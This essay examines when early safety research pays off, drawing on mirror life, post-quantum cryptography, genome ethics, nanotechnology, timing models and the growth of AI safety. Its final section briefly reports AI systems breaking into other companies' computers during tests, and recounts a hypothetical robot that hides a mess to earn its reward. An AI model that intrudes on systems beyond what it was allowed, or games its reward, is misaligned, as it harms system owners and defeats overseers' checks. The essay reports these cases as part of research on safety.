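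The warning has spread quickly. The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers and the World Health Organization both published briefings in 2026. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly said that mirror organisms "should never be created", and the British government promised to work on the risk, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The most concrete result came about nineteen months after the warning, when a footnote to the American policy of July 2026 included creating mirror organisms in the research that federal agencies may not fund.

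A funding ban matters because public money had paid for such projects before, but it would not stop a private laboratory or a secret state programme. Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States work openly with China and commit to not making mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. The Soviet programme shows that a promise is weak without inspection, but not that secrecy would work better. A mirror bacterium would also be an unusually bad weapon, because the country that used it might not survive.

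### Asilomar after fifty years

Mirror life was also on the agenda when biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes how the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought together 300 people from six continents for four days. The programme listed by Inf'OGM (2025), a French group critical of genetically modified organisms, included biological weapons and the use of altered organisms outside containment, two topics that the organisers of the 1975 meeting had avoided or barely touched.

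Inviting a wider range of people to the new Asilomar conference did not end the argument over who should decide. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which campaigners and academics questioned the meeting's democratic legitimacy and said scientists should not regulate themselves. Science for the People had made much the same complaint in its letter to the first conference.

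The participants wrote separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", rather than trying to agree on one set of rules. They published any entreaty that at least 10% of attendees endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. This low threshold lets a minority put a warning on record without waiting for everyone else, but a government reading an entreaty cannot tell whether most of the participants supported it. There was also no committee ready to turn the entreaties into rules in 2025, as the RAC had been for the conference's statement in 1975.

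## What happened in other fields that started early?

Unlike participants in the 2025 Asilomar meeting, cryptographers preparing for quantum computers had a public body ready to turn their work into rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets encryption standards for US civilian agencies, and software makers in much of the world adopt them.

### A warning from 1994

Most secure connections on the internet start with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main methods, each user publishes a number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone who can recover the primes can read the user's messages.

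In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that would use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could quickly find the prime factors of a large number. Nobody had built one. Shor's method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and track the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four again. Because the pattern repeats every four steps, the method raises 7 to half that power, 7², which is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it. Shor's method would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main kind of public-key cryptography.

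Quantum computers have been slow to develop. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), a review by a company that carries traffic for many websites, reports that 15 was still the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating. But well over half of the experts in a 2024 survey thought there was at least an even chance that one would break standard RSA within 15 years. Better software can also bring that date forward. In 2025 the quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney cut the estimated size of the machine needed from about 20 million qubits, its basic units, to under one million. If the number of qubits doubled every 18 months, which is only a guess, his reduction would bring the date forward by about seven years.

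An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic now and read it once the machine exists. If a secret has to last ten years and the new codes take ten years to install, the work has to start at least 20 years before the machine arrives.

Cryptographers had some luck, because most of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, is older than Shor's paper. Some of it dates from the 1970s. They held their first international workshop on the subject in 2006, and NIST asked for candidate designs in 2016, 22 years after Shor's paper.

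### Breaking the candidates first

NIST received 82 submissions and let anyone attack them. Several that had looked strong failed. Cloudflare and Google tried out a design called SIKE on live internet connections in 2018, and in 2022 two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. The companies had combined SIKE with an ordinary elliptic-curve method, so those connections still had their usual protection. Another design, Rainbow, reached the final round before a researcher broke it, also in 2022. NIST later ran a second contest for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Within about seven months, cryptographers had completely broken ten of the 40 entries.

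These attacks served the same purpose as the reactors that engineers wrecked in Idaho, but they cost much less, and NIST could wait for the results before choosing a standard.

In August 2024 NIST published three standards. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key, and the other two are for signatures. ML-KEM and the main signature standard, ML-DSA, use mathematical objects called lattices. In simplified form, the user publishes *A* and *b* and keeps *s* secret:

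b = A × s + e

where *A* is a large table of numbers, *s* and *b* are lists of numbers, and *e* is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* with school algebra. With them, the best known methods take far too long, even on a quantum computer.

Earlier that year, cryptographers were alarmed when Yilei Chen, a computer scientist, announced a quantum method for solving some related lattice problems. Experts found a fatal error in it within ten days. NIST has since chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM, though it is slower and sends more data.

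### The threat that came first

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers discovered them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

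NIST had planned those standards to protect against large quantum computers, which still do not exist. They are useful against a different threat because the designers replaced the vulnerable mathematics instead of patching it against one kind of attack. A replacement based on different mathematics helps whenever the old mathematics fails, whoever or whatever finds the flaw. David Collingridge similarly argued for keeping a second design available.

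Starting early mostly gains time. NIST took eight years to get from its call for designs to its first standards. If it had waited until December 2026 to start, the same pace would have produced standards in late 2034. NIST would surely have worked faster, but that would have left less time to discover that a design like SIKE was insecure.

There is some doubt about the new standards too. In November 2026 Anthropic published a different set of AI-found results, including a quantum method for attacking the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the method becomes efficient only for lattices far larger than those in the standards. Against the smallest versions in use, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group expects the method to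 improve, and wants NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in lattice mathematics over the long run.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its standards. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST seems to have meant the published lattice results. Assurance about the undisclosed weaknesses therefore comes mainly from the two companies that found them.

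### A standard is not yet a defence

To connect safely, a browser and a website agree on a key, and the website proves its identity with a signed certificate. Without the certificate, an attacker could pose as the website and agree on a key with the visitor. By December 2026 the move to post-quantum cryptography was well advanced for key agreement but had hardly begun for certificates.

| Part of the web | Share using or supporting post-quantum methods |
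|---|---|
| Human traffic to Cloudflare, October 2025 | Just over 50% |
| Human connections to Cloudflare, December 2026 | 73% |
| The 100,000 most popular sites, September 2025 | 39% |
| Customers' own servers behind Cloudflare, October 2025 | 3.7% |
| Public identity certificates, October 2025 | None |

The December figure comes from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), which notes that those connections still used the older kind of certificate.

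*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that key agreement went ahead of signatures because a spy can store traffic for years and decrypt it later, while a forger needs a working attack at the moment of the connection. This order made sense for a quantum computer that everyone would see coming, but it leaves less margin if someone finds a weakness without warning.

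Some of the delay came from small technical obstacles. The smallest version of ML-KEM sends 1,568 bytes to agree on a key, compared with 64 for the usual elliptic-curve method. The larger opening messages no longer fit in a single network packet, and some equipment had been built on the assumption that they would. Cloudflare estimates that without this problem, Chrome could have started using post-quantum key agreement widely about five years earlier. Cloudflare's own internal upgrade also took a big effort. In 2023 the company asked every engineering team to stop work and check its connections, and two years later it still had some left to change.

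The recent discoveries have led federal offices and companies to push for a faster upgrade. The National Security Agency (NSA) called for one in a joint statement with two other federal offices on 2 December. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for completing the upgrade from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs to the first half of 2027. The federal deadline had already moved from 2035 to 2030, Otto reports. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade will cost far more than a planned one and could knock out important systems.

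Even though the change was planned, the White House estimated in 2024 that it would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. The early research saved cryptographers from inventing new codes in a hurry, but organisations that postponed installing them now face late refits like those that made reactors so expensive. If an eavesdropper has already recorded a message encrypted with the old methods, no one can protect it now.

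### A guaranteed budget for ethics

The US government can order its agencies to use NIST's standards. The scholars who studied the ethics of the Human Genome Project had a secure budget, but nobody had to act on what they wrote.

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and sequenced human DNA. James Watson, who had voted against the Asilomar statement in 1975, was its first director at NIH. In 1988 he announced that he would set aside part of the budget to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications. NIH began with 3% of its genome budget and later raised the share to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, which ran the project with NIH, set aside about 3%. The project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, so 3% to 5% of the total would be $81 million to $135 million.

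The money paid for hundreds of studies, along with conferences and teaching materials. Researchers examined privacy, the use of genetic information by employers and insurers, and how doctors introduced new tests. Some of the work was practical, such as trials in the early 1990s of how best to offer people a test for the cystic fibrosis gene, before such testing became routine.

The programme's best-known link to policy is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. People feared that insurers might refuse to cover them, or employers might refuse to hire them, if a test showed a high risk of disease. In 1995 a working group from the programme and a national breast cancer initiative recommended that health insurers not use genetic information to deny cover or set prices. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill that year. Congress passed a partial protection in 1996 but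 did not pass the full law until May 2008, thirteen years after the recommendations. The law covers health insurance and employment, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance.

The danger was real, though documented cases were rare. In 2001 federal officials sued a railway company for secretly running genetic tests on workers who had reported wrist injuries. It is harder to judge how much the programme contributed to the law. Its researchers supplied evidence and wording, and the project's later director, Francis Collins, lobbied for the bill for years. But patient groups lobbied too, and many states had passed their own laws. The programme probably improved the law and may have helped it pass sooner, but it still took thirteen years, even though almost nobody in Congress voted against it in the end.

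Critics said from early on that the programme could study policy but not make it. In 1992 a House committee called for an independent body to advise on genetic policy, partly because the programme was part of the agencies whose project it was supposed to examine. In 1996 outside reviewers also recommended that other bodies take over its policy work.

The history of genetic testing supports the critics. In 1997, a task force that the programme helped create called for closer oversight of whether new tests were accurate and useful. The FDA did not complete a general rule for tests that laboratories develop themselves until 2024, and a federal court struck it down in 2025. NIH's recombinant DNA committee had fewer scholars behind it in 1976, but biologists who ignored its rules could lose their grants.

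### Nanotechnology's two dangers

In nanotechnology, which deals with materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across, safety advocates and government researchers worried about different things.

Safety work on nanotechnology began with its advocates. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines called assemblers that would build things by placing atoms precisely, and warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control. In 1999 the Foresight Institute, which he had helped to found, held a workshop to draft safety guidelines, modelled partly on the recombinant DNA rules. The main guideline was that nobody should make a machine that could copy itself in the natural environment, and nobody has come close to building one. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague argued that factories based on his ideas would not need such machines.

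Many chemists thought assemblers were impossible. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too fat and sticky to put atoms in the right places. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with molecular machinery. *Chemical and Engineering News* printed their exchange in December 2003. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of runaway machines.

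By then the federal government was spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, nearly all of it on chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser writes in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) that officials largely excluded Drexler and set his ideas aside in favour of more feasible work.

The more immediate danger was that workers might breathe in very small particles and fibres. In fiscal 2006 the government reported spending $37.7 million on research into health, safety and environmental risks, about 3% of its nanotechnology budget. Congress's auditors checked the 119 projects behind that figure and found that 22 were not mainly about risk. Spending later rose to around $100 million a year, or about 5% of the budget.

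Some of this work was timely. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes, injected into the body cavity of mice, caused inflammation much like that from asbestos. In 2013 the US institute for workplace safety recommended a very low limit on the amount of nanotubes and similar fibres in factory air. Manufacturers were still making fairly small quantities of these materials, whereas asbestos had been widely used for decades before governments restricted it. But employers are not required to follow the limit.

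The two efforts had almost nothing in common except the word "nanotechnology". Drexler's guidelines came very early, for a machine that may never exist. The research on particles was less original but has been far more useful. It began when products were already reaching the market, and it drew on what toxicologists knew about dust and asbestos.

### How young fields grow, and how they stunt themselves

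Luke Muehlhauser wrote his study for a large charitable funder, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, which wanted to know how to build up a new field. He concluded that most of the obvious methods often work. When funders of a young academic subject pay for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, people usually take part.

He examined bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, most closely. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and other funders spent roughly $10 million to $20 million on it. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. The genome project's ethics programme could therefore recruit from an established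 profession.

The founders of bioethics also had an opportunity that funding could not have created. Muehlhauser argues that American doctors had neglected medical ethics, so when commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s, bioethicists were the ones available. He thinks the funders were lucky to have such a large effect, and notes that people still disagree about whether the effect was good. That question matters more for safety research than the number of professors.

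Other fields grew by similar means. The John A. Hartford Foundation made 560 grants, worth $451 million, to build up medical care for older people in the United States. The lawyer Henry Manne ran short economics courses for judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. Conservative legal groups had less success at first with regional law firms, which depended on local businesses. Their funders commissioned a critical report in 1980 and moved their money elsewhere. Hardly any early safety efforts in nuclear power or genetics had such an outside review while there was still time to change course.

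Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's version of the subject, hardly grew, and neither did cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Muehlhauser found that advocates in both fields appealed to the general public before doing much technical work, and spoke dismissively of the scientists in the nearest established field. Those scientists resented the publicity and kept the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist, specialists in the biology of freezing changed their society's bylaws to refuse cryonicists as members.

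Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain whether the quarrels made any difference. Both fields may have failed to grow simply because their central claims were doubtful. Asilomar offers some support for the idea that the quarrels mattered, since its organisers were leading members of the field they wanted to restrain and nobody could dismiss them as outsiders. But they also had a technique that plainly worked, which Drexler did not.

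### The efforts nobody wrote up

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in 2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. The second reason biases the sample toward fields that became important, because those are the fields historians write about. A committee that warned of something that never happened and then ran out of money leaves few records.

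Selective reporting can make early work look much more successful than it was. Suppose 100 groups start early work on some danger and 20 of them achieve something useful. If historians write up 16 of the 20 successes but only 8 of the 80 failures, a reader will find 24 cases, two thirds of them successful, even though only one fifth of the groups succeeded.

The same objection applies to nuclear safety and recombinant DNA. They are the best-documented cases because reactors and genetic engineering became huge industries and famous scientists took part in the early debates. The written record probably omits some successes too, such as a hazard that an engineer removed from a design so early that everyone forgot it. But such successes usually needed little organised research, so the record most likely makes early programmes look better than they were.

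Including known disappointments helps a little. Muehlhauser looked at two fields that barely grew, and nanotechnology's guidelines for self-copying machines are a fair example of early work that nobody has needed. But even these efforts had enough supporters to leave books and archives behind. A better method would be to list the efforts under way in some past year and find out what became of each. NIST's contests come close to this on a small scale, because the failed designs are on record beside the winners. From these records we can count how often clever people were wrong about a code's strength, but not how often a whole safety programme comes to nothing.

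The date someone picks the cases also matters. For years, experts have tended to say that a quantum computer able to break today's codes might be about 15 years away. Someone choosing examples in 2020 could reasonably have listed post-quantum cryptography as a costly preparation for a machine that never seemed to get any closer.

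## When is it better to start early than to wait?

Anyone deciding in the 1990s whether to work on post-quantum codes had to guess when the danger would arrive and what form it would take. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He was writing about existential risks, such as human extinction, but most of his reasoning also applies to smaller dangers. He found one factor that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

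### Five factors

Nearsightedness is the factor that favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord imagines a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might later discover that a different danger was more serious, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

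Course setting means working out which direction to take and switching to it. A group training the wrong specialists wastes more effort the longer it continues, so an early correction is worth more than a late one.

Self-improvement is anything that permanently increases what a person or organisation can do and needs little upkeep. Someone who gets a degree at 20 has more years to use it than someone who gets it at 50. Ord also includes political influence and steps that make an organisation less likely to collapse.

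Work on growth increases how much work can be done later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can be much faster. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, but only until most of the people who are easily interested have joined. He also warns that a movement may lose its original values or fall apart if it grows too fast.

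Serial depth is the number of research stages that must happen in order, as builders must finish one storey before starting the next. Adding people can't shorten such a sequence much. Ord was least sure of this factor. The business examples he knew of needed a couple of years at most, and he could not say whether starting sooner was worth the risk of working on the wrong problem.

### Capacity first, with exceptions

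Ord concluded that early effort should go mainly into general capacity, such as skilled people, money and influence, because it can be applied to whatever problem proves important. He thought specific research should mostly wait until the danger is closer, if that leaves time for all its stages. Specific research on existential risk, he estimated, could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as the same research later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He was planning for AI that experts expected in 25 to 35 years.

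He allowed some exceptions. Researchers may have to study a danger early to find out whether it is credible and which part matters most. Early results can also make a subject respectable enough to attract established academics, and they give donors and recruits something concrete to support.

Ord argued that these exceptions fit his general view, since the research is valuable for its effect on direction or growth. That makes his conclusion hard to test, because almost any early research that proved useful could count as an exception afterwards. His advice is more useful if researchers say in advance which decision their results could change or whom their work might attract.

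### If the danger might come soon

Ord's advice suits a danger that is decades away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked what to do when nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives in ten years, while many others will be able to work on one that arrives in fifty. The earlier danger will therefore receive less work in total, so each extra hour spent on it should make more difference.

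Whether it is better to start early depends on how quickly returns diminish. For a problem of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the expected benefit rises with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. If a problem will receive *x* units of work in total, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/*x*. An extra researcher is then worth ten times as much on a problem that gets ten researchers as on one that gets a hundred.

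He applied this to two cases. In case *S*, human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in case *L* it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The relative value of extra work on the two is:

v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

Here *v* is the value of an extra unit of work and *p* is the probability of the case. The relevance of today's work, after allowing for nearsightedness, is *n*, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that *S* was 0.22 times as likely as *L*, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that *L* would receive ten times as much work:

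0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work on the early case was therefore about three times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger until the deadline. The ratio h(L)/h(S) then replaces the last two terms, where *h* is the amount of work people have already done. With a median estimate of 3 for this ratio, the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours the later case. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions, and drew only the weak conclusion that people should probably do more for the early case. He also thought people might neglect that case because someone who prepares for a 1% chance will look foolish 99% of the time.

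Ord returned to the subject in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He agreed that direct work is worth more while few people are doing it, but argued that slow projects also keep much of their value because it is uncertain when AI will transform the world. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord thought there was a 1 in 5 chance that AI would transform the world before then, so a book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

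### The value of keeping options open

Economists had studied a related choice for decades. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict the activity that causes it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restated their model using a piece of wild land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits learns what the land is worth before choosing.

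Let *D* be the later benefit if the land is developed, and *P* the later benefit if it is still wild. The value of being able to wait is:

Option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and max means the larger of two amounts. The first term is what the owner can expect if she learns the facts before choosing. The second is what she can expect if she has to choose on averages alone. The first can never be smaller than the second, even if she doesn't mind taking risks.

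Suppose developed land will bring in $60 million later, while wild land will be worth either $100 million or $10 million with equal probability. The average for wild land is $55 million, so an owner who must choose now will develop. An owner who waits will keep the land wild if it turns out to be worth $100 million and develop it otherwise, for an average of $80 million, so the option to wait is worth $20 million. If developing at once would earn an extra $15 million, the owner should still wait, because $80 million is more than the $75 million from developing now.

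Waiting has no such value if nothing new will be learned, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming continues. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but realistic estimates usually favour acting early.

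The expensive, irreversible step with a dangerous technology is usually building it on a large scale, which is also why the Collingridge dilemma is so hard to escape. Option value is therefore mainly an argument for delaying construction while safety research continues, because the research supplies the information that makes the delay worthwhile. Electricity companies gave up that option when they ordered dozens of large reactors before LOFT was ready. Years spent on the wrong safety research can't be recovered either, which supports Ord's point about nearsightedness, but they cost far less than a fleet of reactors.

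People can learn some facts about a technology only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which may spread something dangerous that nobody can take back. Engineers in Idaho destroyed small reactors to learn by doing at a scale where failure was survivable.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a condition for when a pause in AI development to do safety research reduces the total danger:

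m × A > w

Here *m* is the fraction by which a month of research reduces all later danger, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger from running existing systems for another month. In his example of 18 months of rapid progress, a month's pause at the start removes about 8% of the total danger. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good because little danger is left to prevent and the systems already running are very dangerous.

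In this model, early research has an advantage because it protects everything that comes after it. Waiting can be better if nearsightedness makes early research much less productive than later research. Gan (2026) calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before a laboratory should shift its safety effort, relative to customer service, towards the end. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), judging by the interests of people already alive, often favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

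### Thirty years or five: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *T* be the lead time in years, and let an hour of specific research in the final year be worth 1. Each year further from the danger cuts the chance that the research is well aimed by 8%, so an hour of it now is worth:

N = 0.92^T

With 30 years to go, *N* is 0.08. That means a 92% chance of misdirection, roughly in line with Ord's guess.

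An hour of training produces nothing for four years and then a quarter of an hour of research every year until the danger arrives. Those later hours may also be misdirected, so for a lead time of at least five years the training is worth:

G = 0.25 × (1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + … + 0.92^(T−5))

The 1 stands for research in the final year, and the last term stands for the trainee's first year of research.

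There is also a programme of ten research stages, each lasting eighteen months, that cannot overlap. It takes 15 years however many people join.

| Lead time | Specific research now (N) | Training now (G) | Research saved for the final year | Ten-stage programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.08 | 2.8 | 1 | Can wait 15 years |
| 20 years | 0.19 | 2.3 | 1 | Can wait 5 years |
| 15 years | 0.29 | 1.9 | 1 | Must start now |
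| 10 years | 0.43 | 1.2 | 1 | Only 6 stages possible |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1 | Only 3 stages possible |

Training is the best use of a single hour if the danger is nine or more years away. At eight years, saving the hour for the final year is better. At six years or less, training is worse than doing specific research immediately. The value of 1 for a saved hour applies only if a few people wait. If everyone waited, they would crowd into the same few problems, and Ord warns against hoarding research until the last possible year.

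The ten-stage programme changes the ranking at 15 years. An hour saved for the final year is useless for the first stage, because nine more stages have to follow it. Researchers must begin 15 years ahead, when an hour's work has only a 29% chance of being well aimed. If the lead time is 30 years, they can spend up to half of it training people and choosing a direction. If it is ten years, they need a shorter route, perhaps a cruder precaution.

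Uncertainty about when the results will be needed strengthens the case for starting a long programme early. If the lead time is equally likely to be 15 or 30 years, postponing the first stage of a 15-year programme by even one year creates a 50% chance that it will finish too late.

### What lasted from the early reactor and DNA work

The histories of reactors and recombinant DNA mostly support Ord's preference for general capacity.

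| Early investment | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safeguards Committee, 1947 | General | Still advises on reactors as the ACRS |
| Reactor testing station, Idaho, 1949 | General | Used for BORAX, SPERT and, in 1978, LOFT |
| Formula for empty land around a reactor, by 1948 | Specific | Gave way to containment in the 1950s |
| Containment buildings, 1950s | Specific | Held at Three Mile Island in 1979 |
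| Local biosafety committees, 1976 | General | Still at work, and NIH wants to give them more to do |
| Containment levels for each source of DNA, 1976 | Specific | Mostly gone by 1980 |
| Weakened bacterium χ1776, by 1977 | Specific | Unnecessary for most work by 1980 |

Containment buildings are the main exception. They are useful only for reactors, but the one at Three Mile Island worked in an accident quite unlike the runaway reactions that early designers feared most. Safety work on a specific technology seems to stay useful if it protects against many kinds of failure, including some that its designers did not imagine.

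Survival is an imperfect test of usefulness. Committees have members and budgets, so they can outlive their usefulness. Some specific work was meant to be temporary, and NIH followed the Asilomar scientists' own plan when it dropped most of the containment levels. The research on whether *E. coli* K-12 could cause an epidemic was also specific, but it fits Ord's first exception because it helped persuade NIH to change course.

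General capacity could not replace every specific result. The AEC had trained engineers, a testing station and an expert committee, but it did not have the LOFT results when it needed them. LOFT took fifteen years to plan and build, far longer than Ord's business examples. Some of that time was avoidable delay, but even a well-run project would have had to design the reactor, then build it, then test it.

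An older case shows nearsightedness more clearly. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes how the physicist Leo Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and foresaw its use in explosives. He wanted the patent kept secret. The British War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. Secrecy could not stop other scientists from discovering fission in 1938. Szilárd tried again in 1939 and 1940, and achieved more because his colleagues could now see the danger too. He and his allies persuaded many leading physicists and journal editors to withhold results that might help Germany.

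### Are the numbers only guesses?

Critics can fairly object that these models put precise numbers on guesses. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave values from 0.17 to 1.7 for the relative likelihood of early AI. His first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with the lowest answers to all three questions and 153 with the highest. Nobody held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt accepted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion. A different assumption about diminishing returns could also change it.

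Models also differ on how fast donors should spend their money. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated that donors should spend 25% to 35% of their capital each year this decade if there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2030. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never went above 5%, even if AI arrived soon.

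One reply is that both models at least have donors spending faster when the danger is closer. Cook and Corlouer's spending rate falls to between 5% and 15% if the even-chance date is 2050. The other modeler admits that their model is wrong but thinks it "might still be correct in the ways that matter".

Models that only compare two uses of time also avoid some errors. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that common mistakes have greatly inflated estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. A mistake that makes early and late work both look ten times too valuable doesn't change how they compare, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to do either.

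Decision makers who reject the numbers still have to choose when to start, and their choice will rest on unstated guesses. Writing those guesses down shows which ones matter. In the worked example, training overtakes immediate research when the lead time reaches seven years. Halving the yearly risk of misdirection from 8% to 4% moves that point to eight years, while doubling the time it takes to train a useful researcher moves it to ten. Neither change alters the ranking at five or 30 years. A funder could therefore learn more from finding out how long training takes than from arguing about the risk of misdirection.

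## What has early work on AI safety yielded?

When Toby Ord published his advice on timing in 2014, hardly anyone worked on AI safety, the attempt to keep AI systems doing what people intend and to limit the harm when they don't. He expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. By late 2026, just twelve years later, AI systems had already broken into other companies' computers during tests.

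### Small grants, then company teams

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, less than a tenth of what the Human Genome Project set aside for ethics.

The following year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper turned a vague worry into five research topics, illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess to earn its reward for a tidy room. Its owner might not be able to check all its work. It might do damage while trying out new methods, or fail in a building unlike the one it trained in.

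OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, soon had safety teams. In 2021 Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Company support was generous but insecure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but broke up the team within a year. Governments joined in at about the same time. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own institute that month. Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

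Stephen McAleese, who counts staff at each organisation, estimated that about 400 people worked in AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which means the field doubled about every two years. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures capability by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. At that pace it would grow 35-fold in three years, compared with the safety field's near-tripling. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

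The figures don't prove that safety work is falling behind, because staff numbers and task lengths measure different things and good AI tools can help a researcher do more. But the AEC was in a similar position in the late 1960s, when its caseload grew much faster than its staff.

### Ord's advice, twelve years on

In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while a subgroup of leading AI researchers said 2050.

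If the worst danger arrives 15 years after Ord wrote, in 2029, rather than 30 years after, the same invented numbers make training people the best use of an hour only until 2020, instead of 2035. The programme of ten research stages would also have had to begin in 2014. Ord's preference for general capacity was reasonable with either lead time.

Twelve years later, a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for the movement Ord helped to start, brought the essay back to readers' attention. Readers discussed whether the movement should have put more effort into raising money, gaining influence and recruiting. One thought the movement still lacked the talent that big problems require, and had several times drawn people away from the groups that were growing best. This is only one reader's impression, but it suggests that the movement had trouble following Ord's advice even when its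 members agreed with it.

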